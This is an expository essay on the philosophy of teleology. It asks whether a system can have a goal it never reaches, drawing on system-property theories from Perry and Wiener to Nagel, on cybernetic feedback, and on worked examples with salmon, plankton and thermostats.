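# Does having a goal require sometimes reaching it?

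## The question and the concepts it needs

A goal is the state of affairs that a piece of behaviour, or the system producing it, is directed at, whether or not it comes about. After years at sea, a salmon swims back upriver to breed in the stream where it hatched. Suppose the stream dried up while the fish was away. The salmon still enters the river, takes the right tributary, and swims on until the water runs out or it is exhausted. It seems right to say that the fish is heading for that stream, although it will never get there. What makes the stream its goal?

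The result of the salmon's journey doesn't show what its goal was, because the salmon died in a shrinking pool. Yet several twentieth-century philosophers hoped to define goals by results. They wanted an account of purpose that a materialist could accept, one that didn't attribute minds to things that lack them or require future events to act on present ones. Their view came to be known as the system-property theory. It holds that to be goal-directed is to show a certain pattern of behaviour, which can be described without mentioning purposes. The theory has to explain what makes a system directed at an outcome it doesn't reach, which is called the problem of failure. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses the example of the salmon and the dry stream, and argues that no version of the theory has solved this problem.

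A condition for having a goal may allow for one kind of failure but not another. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), describes a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys, and scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. The missile could have hit its target, but the scientists could not have found the element however well they searched.

### Goals and functions

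A function is what a trait or part is for, as pumping blood is for the heart. A thing can have a function without having a goal. Okasha's example is a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure, and only activities, processes and the organisms engaged in them can have goals. When a piece of behaviour has a goal, one can usually credit the whole animal with that goal, whereas a function often belongs only to the part. For example, the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer country, and that is also the swallow's goal in flying south.

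Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) classifies their answers. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. His account is etiological, meaning it explains a goal or function by the history that produced the behaviour or trait. Many later philosophers have taken that history to be natural selection. Robert Cummins instead explained a part's function by its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. On organisational accounts, a part has a function when it helps maintain the organism and the organism in turn maintains the part.

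Most of these philosophers want to allow for malfunction, so that a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood but does it badly. Cummins is an exception, since he holds that a heart that cannot pump blood lacks that function. Malfunction is a poor model for missing a goal, because the salmon at the dry stream can miss its goal even if every part of it is working properly.

Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. In 1973, Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish by moving artificial lamps, and that the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that goals and functions can differ but corrects the biology. Light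 is the main cue the plankton respond to, but selection probably favoured the behaviour because it helps them escape predators, and oxygen is unlikely to be involved.

Recent fieldwork supports Okasha. For *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (2026), Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues lowered a camera through a German lake 70 times over four nights. Around the new moon, the water fleas and their relatives were at an average depth of about 9.1 metres by day and 6.9 metres at night. Oxygen was adequate at every depth, so a shortage of it cannot have driven these migrations. The larger animals, which fish can see more easily, avoided bright water most strongly. The team did not measure predation, however, and data from one lake cannot settle what selection favoured in the past.

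Wright's description of the goal is also too strict. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, migrating plankton commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches some threshold, and that depth moves as the light changes. They therefore limit how bright their surroundings get, but don't necessarily keep the brightness constant. In the German lake, temperature and food also affected the animals' positions.

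Okasha questions how far the example generalises. Wright thought that a behaviour's function could be something that accompanies its goal or something that results from it. Okasha accepts the first case, as when safety from fish accompanies darkness, but doubts the second. If a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to a further benefit, then reaching the goal is itself beneficial, and a biologist could call that the function. Which of these effects is called the function is partly a matter of convention.

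Distinguishing a behaviour's goal from its function helps with the problem of failure, because a behaviour can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. A water flea that sinks into dim water and gets eaten there has reached its goal, but the behaviour has failed in its function. In a fishless tank under a lamp, the same animal can reach its goal with nothing to escape from. Past benefit therefore does not automatically show that goals were reached, and anyone who wants to ground goals in the history of selection has to say whether that history contains benefits or goals reached.

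### Plasticity and persistence

System-property theorists rely on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence is the capacity to compensate for disturbances that would prevent an outcome. Both definitions go back to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, among others. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates them with one of Nagel's examples, the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, the muscles change how fast they release water into it, and the level returns to where it was. The system is plastic because it can reach this level from too much water or too little, and persistent because it compensates for disturbances such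 as drinking and sweating.

Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprinted chapter from 1945, describes salmon that leap at a waterfall again and again until they clear it or fall back exhausted. Their leaping counts as persistence in this sense only if it belongs to a capacity to get past such obstacles.

Both definitions mention an outcome that the system can reach, so they link having a goal to success, though the strength of the link depends on how they are read. Tugby takes the basic form of the theory to assume that systems typically achieve their goals. Bedau describes a weaker link, on which the system need only oscillate around the goal state or approach it ever more closely. One could weaken the link further, since both features are capacities and a system can have a capacity it never uses. But even on the weaker readings, it is odd to say that a fish has the capacity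 to reach a stream that no longer exists.

### How strong might the link be?

A success requirement is any condition that ties having a goal to reaching it, in fact, in the past or under supposed conditions. The candidates run roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. The system often reaches this goal. This is the frequency requirement.
2. The system has reached this goal at least once.
3. Its ancestors, or others of its kind, have reached it.
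4. The system would reach it under suitable conditions.
5. The system would reach it if its beliefs were true. This is conditional success.
6. The system reaches some of its goals, though perhaps never this one.
7. There is no requirement: a system can have a goal without any success, actual or supposed.

Even salmon that succeed fail the frequency requirement. A Chinook salmon returns to its natal stream to breed once and then dies, so no individual reaches the stream often. Even if one past success were enough, the salmon would still lack the goal throughout its journey. A defender has to count successes across the species or the line of descent, and that means accepting the weaker condition about ancestors and kin.

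The condition about what would happen is a counterfactual, a statement about how things would go if circumstances were different. Dam removals have provided something close to a test. The Elwha Dam in Washington State began operating in 1913 and cut fish off from more than 70 miles of habitat. Less than five months after its removal, adult Chinook were swimming in the national park upstream, according to the National Park Service's *return of the kings* (2012). *Rewilding the upper Klamath River Basin* describes a similarly rapid return after demolition ended in October 2024 on a river whose dams had restricted fish for over a century. Fish stopped by one of these dams in, say, 1950 probably had the goal of getting upstream, since they would have gone if they could, but the evidence is indirect. The fish that did go upstream were different fish, and most had presumably hatched below the dam,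 so the upper river was not their natal stream. Their journey fits a goal of reaching any good spawning ground much better than a goal of reaching the natal stream.

Conditional success is a special case of the counterfactual condition in which the agent's beliefs determine which conditions are suitable. It fits the example of the scientists searching for an element that does not exist, because their methods might have found the element if they had been right that it existed. It does not obviously apply to anything without beliefs, and whether salmon have beliefs is disputed.

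A different reason to require some success concerns the agent as a whole. Okasha argues that a person's actions should tend to further that person's goals. Small lapses are common, but if they become too many or too great, we can no longer tell what the person believes or is trying to do. A person can therefore have a goal they never reach, as long as they reach enough of their other goals.

Someone who rejects every requirement of success must say what else gives a thing its goal. The usual candidate is an inner state that represents the goal. Okasha thinks this is the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes, provided that "represents" covers states that are not conscious. The salmon would then be heading for its natal stream because something inside it represents that stream and guides its swimming. But having a goal may still depend on success, if we can't explain what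 the inner state represents without mentioning occasions when it led the fish, or its ancestors, to the right place.

### What makes a goal, and how anyone can tell

Each of these conditions can answer either of two questions: what makes something a system's goal, and how an observer can tell what the goal is. The fact that a system often reaches an outcome is excellent evidence that the outcome is its goal, but it may still be a poor definition of having that goal, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself.

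Okasha argues that Nagel confuses how people tell that a process has a goal with what makes it goal-directed. Nagel was arguing against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, controls it. Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program. People reliably judge that a process has a goal by watching it unfold, so Nagel looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. Okasha replies that this shows only how people usually recognise goal-directed processes. Mayr's program could still be what makes them goal-directed, since hidden causes often make things what they are. Okasha has other doubts about the program, since genes respond to their surroundings far more than a fixed set of instructions would. Tugby draws the same distinction, arguing that patterns of behaviour, and truths about what a system would do,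 may be evidence of its goal without constituting it.

Nagel's point still holds as a claim about evidence. Tugby notes that one can test for plasticity and persistence while knowing little about a system's machinery, by placing the system in varied situations and watching whether it adjusts. Russell lists other signs: action stops when the goal is reached, usually continues when it is not, and may switch to another method. These signs are fallible, as cases of failure show. Russell cites a flicker, a North American woodpecker, that laid 71 eggs in 73 days while someone took an egg a day from its nest, always leaving one behind. Flickers usually lay five to nine eggs. The bird's behavior suggests that its goal was a full clutch, but a bird that simply lays whenever its nest looks too empty would have done the same.

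Underdetermination occurs when observed behaviour fits several different goals equally well. Tugby's example is a baby who cries at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, but because the crying led to none of them, the outcome doesn't show which. How serious this is depends on what makes something a goal. If a goal is something inside the baby, the parents just don't know what the baby wanted, but if goals are only a matter of behaviour, there may be no fact about what the baby wanted. Tugby regards this second possibility as the deeper problem for theories like Nagel's.

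Definitions and counterexamples are evidence about what makes something a goal. One clear case of a goal without the required success refutes the requirement, provided that people agree about the case, and Tugby warns that such judgments rest on intuitions about how widely a concept applies. Thought experiments about impossible goals can refute a requirement in the same way, but they depend on the same kind of intuitions. Legal practice adds judgments that courts have had to defend when a defendant's liberty depended on them. But courts also consider policy, so a conviction for an attempt that could never have worked is better evidence of what the law will punish than of what a goal is.

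Formal models that infer goals from behaviour show what an observer could work out, under stated assumptions, from actions that failed to achieve the goal. Using them to explain what it is to have a goal requires a further premise, and Daniel Dennett's work supplies one. As Okasha reports Dennett's view, the only question is whether it is useful to take the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

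Experiments on attribution examine how people and animals judge what goal an action has. If an infant picks out the goal of a failed action, the infant did not need to see that action succeed. But the infant may be wrong, and Okasha cites research suggesting that humans, from an early age, see purpose where there is none. Cases where an animal's behaviour continues without its usual result bear more directly on what makes something a goal, because they can show that present success does not sustain the behaviour. Ruling out past success as well requires evidence about what the animal has learned and what its ancestors did.

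## Definitions of purpose by observed results

The attempt to define goals by results developed between a 1917 essay and Ernest Nagel's lectures of 1977. The writers involved mostly used the word "purpose" where later philosophers use "goal." They all wanted purpose to be something an observer could find in the world, but they disagreed more than their critics suggest about how much success it requires.

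### From tendency to the behaviour-cycle

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry provisionally defined an action as having a purpose when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. An action can meet this definition without succeeding, since the expectation can turn out to be false. Perry then asked whether purpose could instead be defined by the direction in which a process moves, without mentioning expectations.

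Perry argued that a process does not have a purpose just because it reliably reaches an end state. A body that is slowing down tends towards rest, and cooling water tends towards ice, but he saw no purpose in either. The end state catches our attention, yet it plays no greater part in determining the process than the states before it. For a process to have a purpose, it must happen because it leads to a particular result and not some other.

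Adaptation looked more promising to Perry. Suppose an organism is in state O₁, the environment acts on it (Eₐ), and the organism's response (Oᵣ) cancels the effect:

O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

Perry called this a tendency to maintain equilibrium, as distinct from merely tending towards it. An ordinary clock tends towards equilibrium as it runs down, but a self-winding clock also has a mechanism that restores the tension in its spring. According to Perry, the proof of such a mechanism is that the system's action is "regularly complementary to varying disturbances". The word "regularly" is as close as Perry comes to a frequency requirement, and it concerns how one proves that the mechanism exists. One of his examples is looser than the equation. When food runs short, animals search harder, which improves their chances of finding some, though many of those searches will fail.

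Four years later, Bertrand Russell (not the E. S. Russell who described the leaping salmon) proposed a definition that gave results a larger role. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he defined a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless interrupted. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by leaving the animal quiet for a while. A hungry animal roams until it eats and then rests, so it desired food. A stone rolling downhill has no such cycle, because it "shows no pertinacity" and any ledge will stop it.

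Russell held that in creatures with minds, a sensation, belief or other mental occurrence can start the cycle. He called the property of causing such a cycle "discomfort", and used "pleasure" for a property of the mental occurrences that end it. On this view, people can be wrong about what they desire, because they may expect one thing to bring relief when only another will.

Russell's definition doesn't require frequent success. A cycle has to reach its result only once, and only if it isn't interrupted. But the purpose of an interrupted cycle can only be the result that would have ended it. The definition relies on the words "tending to cause" to cover all such cases, but doesn't explain the phrase.

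Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the other half of the definition in his *Philosophical Remarks*, written around 1930. Suppose I want to eat an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach, which takes away my appetite. Wittgenstein said that, on Russell's theory, the punch was what I wanted.

Russell could reply that looking for an apple does not tend to cause punches. That is usually true, but even a result that regularly follows a behaviour and ends it need not be its goal. A hungry child's begging might regularly provoke a blow that takes away the child's appetite. The begging tends to cause the blow and stops when it comes, but the child does not want to be hit.

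Wittgenstein also objected more generally to Russell's use of three things to connect a wish with its fulfilment: the wish, the event, and a feeling of satisfaction by which we recognize the event as the right one. Wittgenstein thought the first two were enough, because the wish itself already settles what would fulfil it. If so, a wish that never comes true is just as definite as one that does. His point is most convincing for people, who can say what they want, and it is less clear how to apply it to animals such as salmon.

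### Feedback, and machines that miss

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a short paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

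In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Using a method they call behaviouristic, they examine what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it, and ignore the object's internal structure.

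The definition does not require success, only that the behaviour can be interpreted as directed towards a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague, but they think the concept is worth keeping because the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". When we lift a glass of water to drink, we select the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. They also deny that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock itself has none because, unlike a target-seeking torpedo, it does not move towards a final condition.

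"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) makes the notion of purpose more precise by reserving the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides the behaviour. A target-seeking torpedo steers according to how far off target it is, and a new error produces a new correction. This definition requires correction towards the goal, which a system can make without ever reaching it.

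"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the example of a machine built to hit a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light produces an even stronger correction in the opposite direction, and the machine overshoots again and misses. Suppose that at each step the machine turns by *k* times its current error *e*, which leaves an error of (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the error becomes 15 degrees on the other side, then 22.5 on the first side, then 33.75 on the other. In both cases the machine turns towards the light at every step. Only the strength of the correction differs, and that hardly seems like a difference in goal.

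Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the second machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth on request, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They write that the purpose "will not be fulfilled", so they clearly think the patient has a purpose.

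They take the goal from outside the behaviour, saying that the machine was designed to hit the light and that someone asked the patient to lift the glass. In later work they gave designers less authority. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people against its designer's intentions. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes another passage from the same work, about a car pursuing a man to run him down. There they ask what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism steered the car. If the answer is "none", then the goal has to be found in the pursuit, whether or not the car ever hits the man.

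### Braithwaite and Nagel

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite treated the idea more formally in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He described behaviour as a causal chain that starts from the system's present state and unfolds under a set of surrounding conditions. He used "variancy" for the collection of all sets of conditions under which the chain would end in the goal, and he counted the behaviour as plastic if its variancy has more than one member. A falcon's hunting is plastic because it can end in a catch whether the prey runs left or right.

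Braithwaite's definition requires success under at least two sets of possible conditions, but it doesn't specify how often those conditions arise. An observer who understood the falcon's nervous system could use causal laws to work out what the variancy contains. Other observers have to rely on what similar behaviour has led to before. Israel Scheffler concluded in 1963 that the theory allows goals to be ascribed only on the basis of such past cases, and in 1997 Lowell Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories. Tugby endorses both criticisms. Nissen's label fits Braithwaite's account of the evidence better than it fits his definition.

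In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel calls a system "directively organised" if its parts respond to a change in one part in a way that maintains the goal state. Suppose a system is in its goal state when three parts have the values A₀, B₀ and C₀. If the first part changed to A₁ and the others stayed the same, the system would leave the goal state. In a directively organised system, the others change to B₁ and C₁, and the new combination also yields the goal state. The system that regulates water in the blood is organised this way.

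Nagel's formula requires compensation to succeed every time within certain limits but allows any number of failures outside them. In "Teleology Revisited" (1977), as Bedau reports it, Nagel's wording is that the system *can* reach the state by different routes and *can* adjust to what threatens it. Tugby's summary of plasticity sets a stronger condition, that the system "achieves" the outcome. Much of the dispute about failure depends on whether a definition requires the system to reach the outcome or only to be able to.

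### The argument for the frequency requirement

None of these five definitions says that a system has a goal only if it often reaches it. The requirement has to be reconstructed from the reasons their authors gave, and the best argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. An observer must read a system's goal from its behaviour, without relying on inner states or a designer's intentions.
2. Behaviour points to an end only if observers have seen behaviour of that kind reach it.
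3. An end that such behaviour has never reached is therefore no better supported than its rivals.
4. Nothing makes an end the system's goal except the support that behaviour gives it.
5. A system therefore cannot have a goal that behaviour of its kind has never reached.
6. One arrival, or a few, could be a coincidence, and only frequent arrival rules this out.
7. A system therefore has a goal only if behaviour of its kind often reaches it.

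Perry would reject the first premise, at least under his provisional definition, which relies on the agent's expectation. Russell accepts it for animals, and he comes close to the second premise when he identifies a purpose with the result that ends a behaviour cycle, but he never requires repeated success. Rosenblueth and colleagues state the first premise as their method, but both of their examples of missing a goal violate it and are also counterexamples to the second. Braithwaite comes closest to accepting both, provided the observer doesn't know the mechanism. Nagel accepts the first, since he thought people recognise goal-directed processes by watching them, but his appeal to abilities doesn't commit him to the second. None of these writers defends premise 6.

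The second premise is the weakest. Someone watching the overshooting machine could move the light around and see the machine turn towards it every time. That would be good evidence that the light matters to what the machine does, although the machine has never hit it. The machine might still be built only to face the light or to come within a metre of it, but that leaves far fewer possible goals than premise 3 suggests. Scheffler's cat, crouching at a hole from which no mouse emerges, is a harder case because there is less behaviour to observe. The usual reply appeals to what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared.

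Premise 4 fits badly with the rest of the theory. Tugby explains that system-property theorists regard goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property, which depends on how a system is organised and not on its history. A new torpedo identical to a hundred that have hit their targets should therefore have the same goal as they do, and would still have it if the others had never been launched. Past hits can be evidence of how the torpedo is organised, but on this theory they can't be what gives it a goal.

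Premise 6 rests on a confusion between frequent success and better-than-chance success. An archer who hits a distant target once in fifty shots does much better than someone who shoots in random directions. Ruling out coincidence requires comparing the archer's record with the results of shooting without aiming, and a low success rate can pass that test.

Stafford Beer, a management consultant, came closest to stating the requirement outright. He coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", and added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. This rules out only constant failure, which is weaker than requiring frequent success. *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...* (Jose, 2022) reports that Beer thought a good observer would infer the purpose from the system's actions "and thus from the resultant state".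 Beer also applied the slogan to the railways. Because his home in west Wales was forty miles from a mainline station, he concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He granted that such conclusions may be absurd, and took them to support his view that observers impute purposes to systems.

Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2025 that if "the purpose of a system is what it does," the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. The hospital's purpose is to cure as many as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The example refutes the slogan but not the claim that having a goal requires sometimes reaching it, since a hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients often succeeds. Alexander's military example comes closer to refuting that claim, because two armies can't both win the same war, yet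 it would be strange to conclude that every losing army was trying to lose.

Many of Alexander's readers defended the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider that it may be succeeding at a hidden one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed but complained that the slogan presents this as the only explanation. The weaker claim is reasonable advice about evidence, but it doesn't work as a definition of purpose because it assumes that a system could have had the stated purpose and failed.

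### Reaching an end without having a goal

A marble placed anywhere on the inside of a bowl settles at the bottom, and if pushed, it settles there again. It is therefore both plastic and persistent. It reaches the bottom almost every time, but nobody thinks the marble and bowl have a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel conceded that without some further condition "well nigh all processes" would count as goal-directed.

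Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. It is unclear which variables he meant. Bedau considers several readings, along with Nagel's own later revision and a proposal by Robert Van Gulick, and finds fault with all of them.

| Condition added to plasticity and persistence | Bedau's objection |
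|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length independently of gravity |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate blood water fail, because each responds only to the water level |
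| Deflecting forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble and bowl pass |
| The link between deflection and restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

The fifth condition is Nagel's considered answer. His example is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the balance depends on how someone has put the system together as well as on the laws of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because nothing brings it back if the bowl is shattered. Against the sixth condition, he imagines a pendulum whose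 length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

Bedau's list leaves out a condition that the earlier authors included. Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and Perry's adapting organism draws on its own reserve. The marble has no reserve, since the energy that brings it back came from the push that sent it up the side of the bowl. The condition excludes marbles and ordinary pendulums, but probably not everything that lacks a goal. A candle flame burns its own wax and straightens up after a draught, and it is hard to see a goal in that.

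Bedau thinks that accepting that marbles have goals would not save the theory, because it also misdescribes broken systems. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a fault and holds the room at 15. It is plastic and persistent with respect to 15 degrees, so under the theory 15 is its goal and the fault counts as a success. Saying that a system has a goal when people take an interest in its end state does not help either. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and a person who cares where a marble comes to rest does not give it a goal by caring.

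Bedau suggests that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anything. If a creature kept its balance using an organ with a marble-like object inside a bowl-like one, the marble would move just as before, but its movement would now benefit the creature and contribute to the goal of staying upright. If Bedau is right, we can't determine whether a system has a goal from a description of its movement alone, however detailed.

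Bedau's proposal also raises the problem of failure again, because a system that never reaches its goal may never benefit anyone. He allows in a note that someone might merely have believed or intended that the system would be of value. This covers a useless machine whose inventor hoped it would be useful, but it is less clear what to say about an animal whose behaviour never benefits it.

### Acorns, lions and "some of the time"

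The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have recently revived parts of the programme. They trace their view, field theory, through cybernetics and Nagel, but they look for the source of direction outside the system. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock 2024) describes the guiding "field" as a physical structure much larger than the thing it guides. The sound from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from rivals. Because the field extends over the whole route, it can guide the torpedo or the beetle from any starting point and correct its course after a disturbance.

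This explains plasticity and persistence, which Nagel had used to define goal-directedness. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, call them only "signature behaviours" of goal-directed things. They also accept physical examples more readily than Nagel did. One is the gravitational field that directs a billiard ball down into a pocket, which closely resembles Bedau's marble. It is therefore difficult for them to exclude the marble, though they may not want to, since they apply their theory to purely physical systems as well as living ones.

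Babcock and McShea write that goal-directed things reach their ends "at least some of the time". They are arguing that such things are not predetermined to reach their ends, though the phrase looks like a mild success requirement when read alone. They think failure has to be possible. If a lion always caught the gazelle, they say, it would have no need to try, and in fact it misses more often than not. Most acorns become food for squirrels, although on this view they too aim at becoming oaks.

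These cases are difficult for the frequency requirement to cover, especially the acorn. A lion that misses today may have caught something last week, but an acorn gets only one chance, and one that a squirrel eats never reaches its end. "Some of the time" can cover that acorn only if the successes of other acorns count.

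## Missed goals and the appeal to what would have happened

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. In 1963 Israel Scheffler used this case to raise two difficulties for theories that define goals by results. First, there is no mouse for the cat to reach, so its goal can't be a relation to a mouse. Second, if a theory stops requiring the cat to catch anything, the cat's crouching fits too many goals.

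### A goal with nothing there

The missing mouse is especially a problem for theories based on feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that attaining a goal requires "signals from the goal" at some time to direct the behaviour. A torpedo that misses a ship still receives such signals, because the ship's noise reaches it. But when the mouse hole is empty, there is no mouse to send the cat a signal.

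A defender of the theory could point out that a mouse might have left a scent there an hour ago. The cat would then be responding to something real, but it isn't trying to catch a scent. According to Tugby, Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the feedback comes from a representation of the target inside the system. That allows for an absent mouse, but it gives up the 1943 paper's method of ignoring what is inside the object.

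Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the 1943 paper while Wiener's book *Cybernetics* was bringing its ideas to a wide audience. Some of the objections concerned definitions; for example, Taylor noted that on the paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. Taylor also restated negative feedback as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. This was meant to express the same idea as the original, but it leaves out the goal, and knowing that something opposes a movement doesn't tell us where the movement is supposed to end. Taylor also saw difficulties in identifying a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

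In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there was little in their earlier paper to which their critic did "not emphatically object". They noted that his objections included one to their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They did not narrow their theory. According to Tugby, they were willing to count even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

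Taylor replied in a second paper the same year, which Tugby credits with an early statement of the problem of missing goals. Taylor's account relied on belief and desire, and used "belief" very broadly. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. An account like this can explain the case of the empty hole, because the cat can want a mouse and believe one is inside. But system-property theorists wanted to explain purpose without attributing beliefs to torpedoes, so they needed a different answer.

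Scheffler considered whether Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the chain of events actually reaches the goal. Braithwaite's theory would then allow the crouching cat to have a goal, but it wouldn't determine which one. Crouching by a hole could be a step towards catching a mouse, catching a bird, or indefinitely many other goals. Scheffler called this form of underdetermination the difficulty of multiple goals.

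### A heater on a cold day

Too many goals can fit even when nothing is missing. Suppose an electric heater gives out 1,000 watts, and its room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. It is 0 °C outdoors, and the room starts at the same temperature. At 4 °C the room is losing 400 watts, which leaves 600 to warm it further. At 8 °C only 200 are left. At 10 °C the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and the temperature stops rising.

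Three such rooms could have settings of 15, 20 and 30 °C. None of the heaters would ever switch off, so the rooms would be at the same temperature at every moment and would all stop warming at 10 °C. If the result determined the goal, all three would have a goal of 10 °C, though none is set to that.

If it were 12 °C outdoors, the rooms could get as warm as 22 °C. The first would settle at 15 °C, with its heater running 30 per cent of the time, and the second at 20 °C, with its heater running 80 per cent of the time. The third room's heater would never switch off, and the room would stop warming at 22 °C. These counterfactuals are already true on the cold day, so they distinguish between rooms that actually behave identically.

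They still leave several possibilities for the third room. It would also reach 22 °C if the thermostat were set to 25 °C or the heater were stuck on. To tell these apart, one has to ask what temperature the room would reach in warmer weather.

| Heater | Room when it is 0 °C outdoors | Room when it is 12 °C outdoors | Room when it is 25 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 15 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | 25 °C |
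| Set to 20 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| Set to 25 °C | 10 °C | 22 °C | 25 °C |
| Set to 30 °C | 10 °C | 22 °C | 30 °C |
| Stuck on | 10 °C | 22 °C | 35 °C |

A room settles at its setting only if the air outdoors is 0 to 10 degrees colder than the setting. In colder weather the heater can't keep up, and in hotter weather the room is too warm even with the heater off. No single kind of weather would reveal all the settings, so an observer has to consider a range of conditions.

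Some rival explanations of a heater's behavior would fit equally well in any weather. Suppose the dial goes up to 200 °C, but the heater burns out when the room reaches 80 °C. Heaters set to 100 and 200 °C would then always warm the room in the same way, and so would a heater stuck on. Warming only the thermostat's sensor would still distinguish them, because the two working thermostats would switch off at different temperatures and the stuck heater would not switch off at all.

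But if a cup of hot tea next to the sensor can switch the heater off while the room is cold, perhaps the heater's goal was only ever a warm sensor. The room and the sensor normally warm up together, and the buyer cares about the room. Taylor's point about human purposes therefore has some force here. An observer can discover the heater's setting without knowing what anyone wants, but may have to ask what the heater is for to choose between the room and the sensor.

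### Removing the obstacles

In his 1976 book *Teleology*, Andrew Woodfield gave a general version of this strategy. He was not a system-property theorist himself, but he considered how Braithwaite might deal with failure. Braithwaite called the conditions under which a behaviour would end in its goal the behaviour's "variancy". On Woodfield's proposal, as Tugby quotes it, behaviour outside its variancy still has the goal G if it would have ended in G without certain obstacles, in conditions that otherwise belong to the variancy. Woodfield also counts the absence of something essential as an obstacle.

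On this account, cold weather is an obstacle for the heater set to 15 °C, and the lack of a mouse is an obstacle for the cat. Another of Scheffler's examples is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. The dog's goal is to get out, because it would have left if the door had opened. None of these statements mentions a desire or an intention, so defenders of the account can still claim to explain goals without appealing to either.

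The system-property theorists Gerd Sommerhoff and Nagel had already used counterfactuals, Sommerhoff to define adaptation in 1950 and Nagel to describe how the body regulates water in the blood. Tugby agrees that counterfactuals probably give such theorists their best chance, but argues that they face the same trouble as philosophers who tried to define dispositions using counterfactuals.

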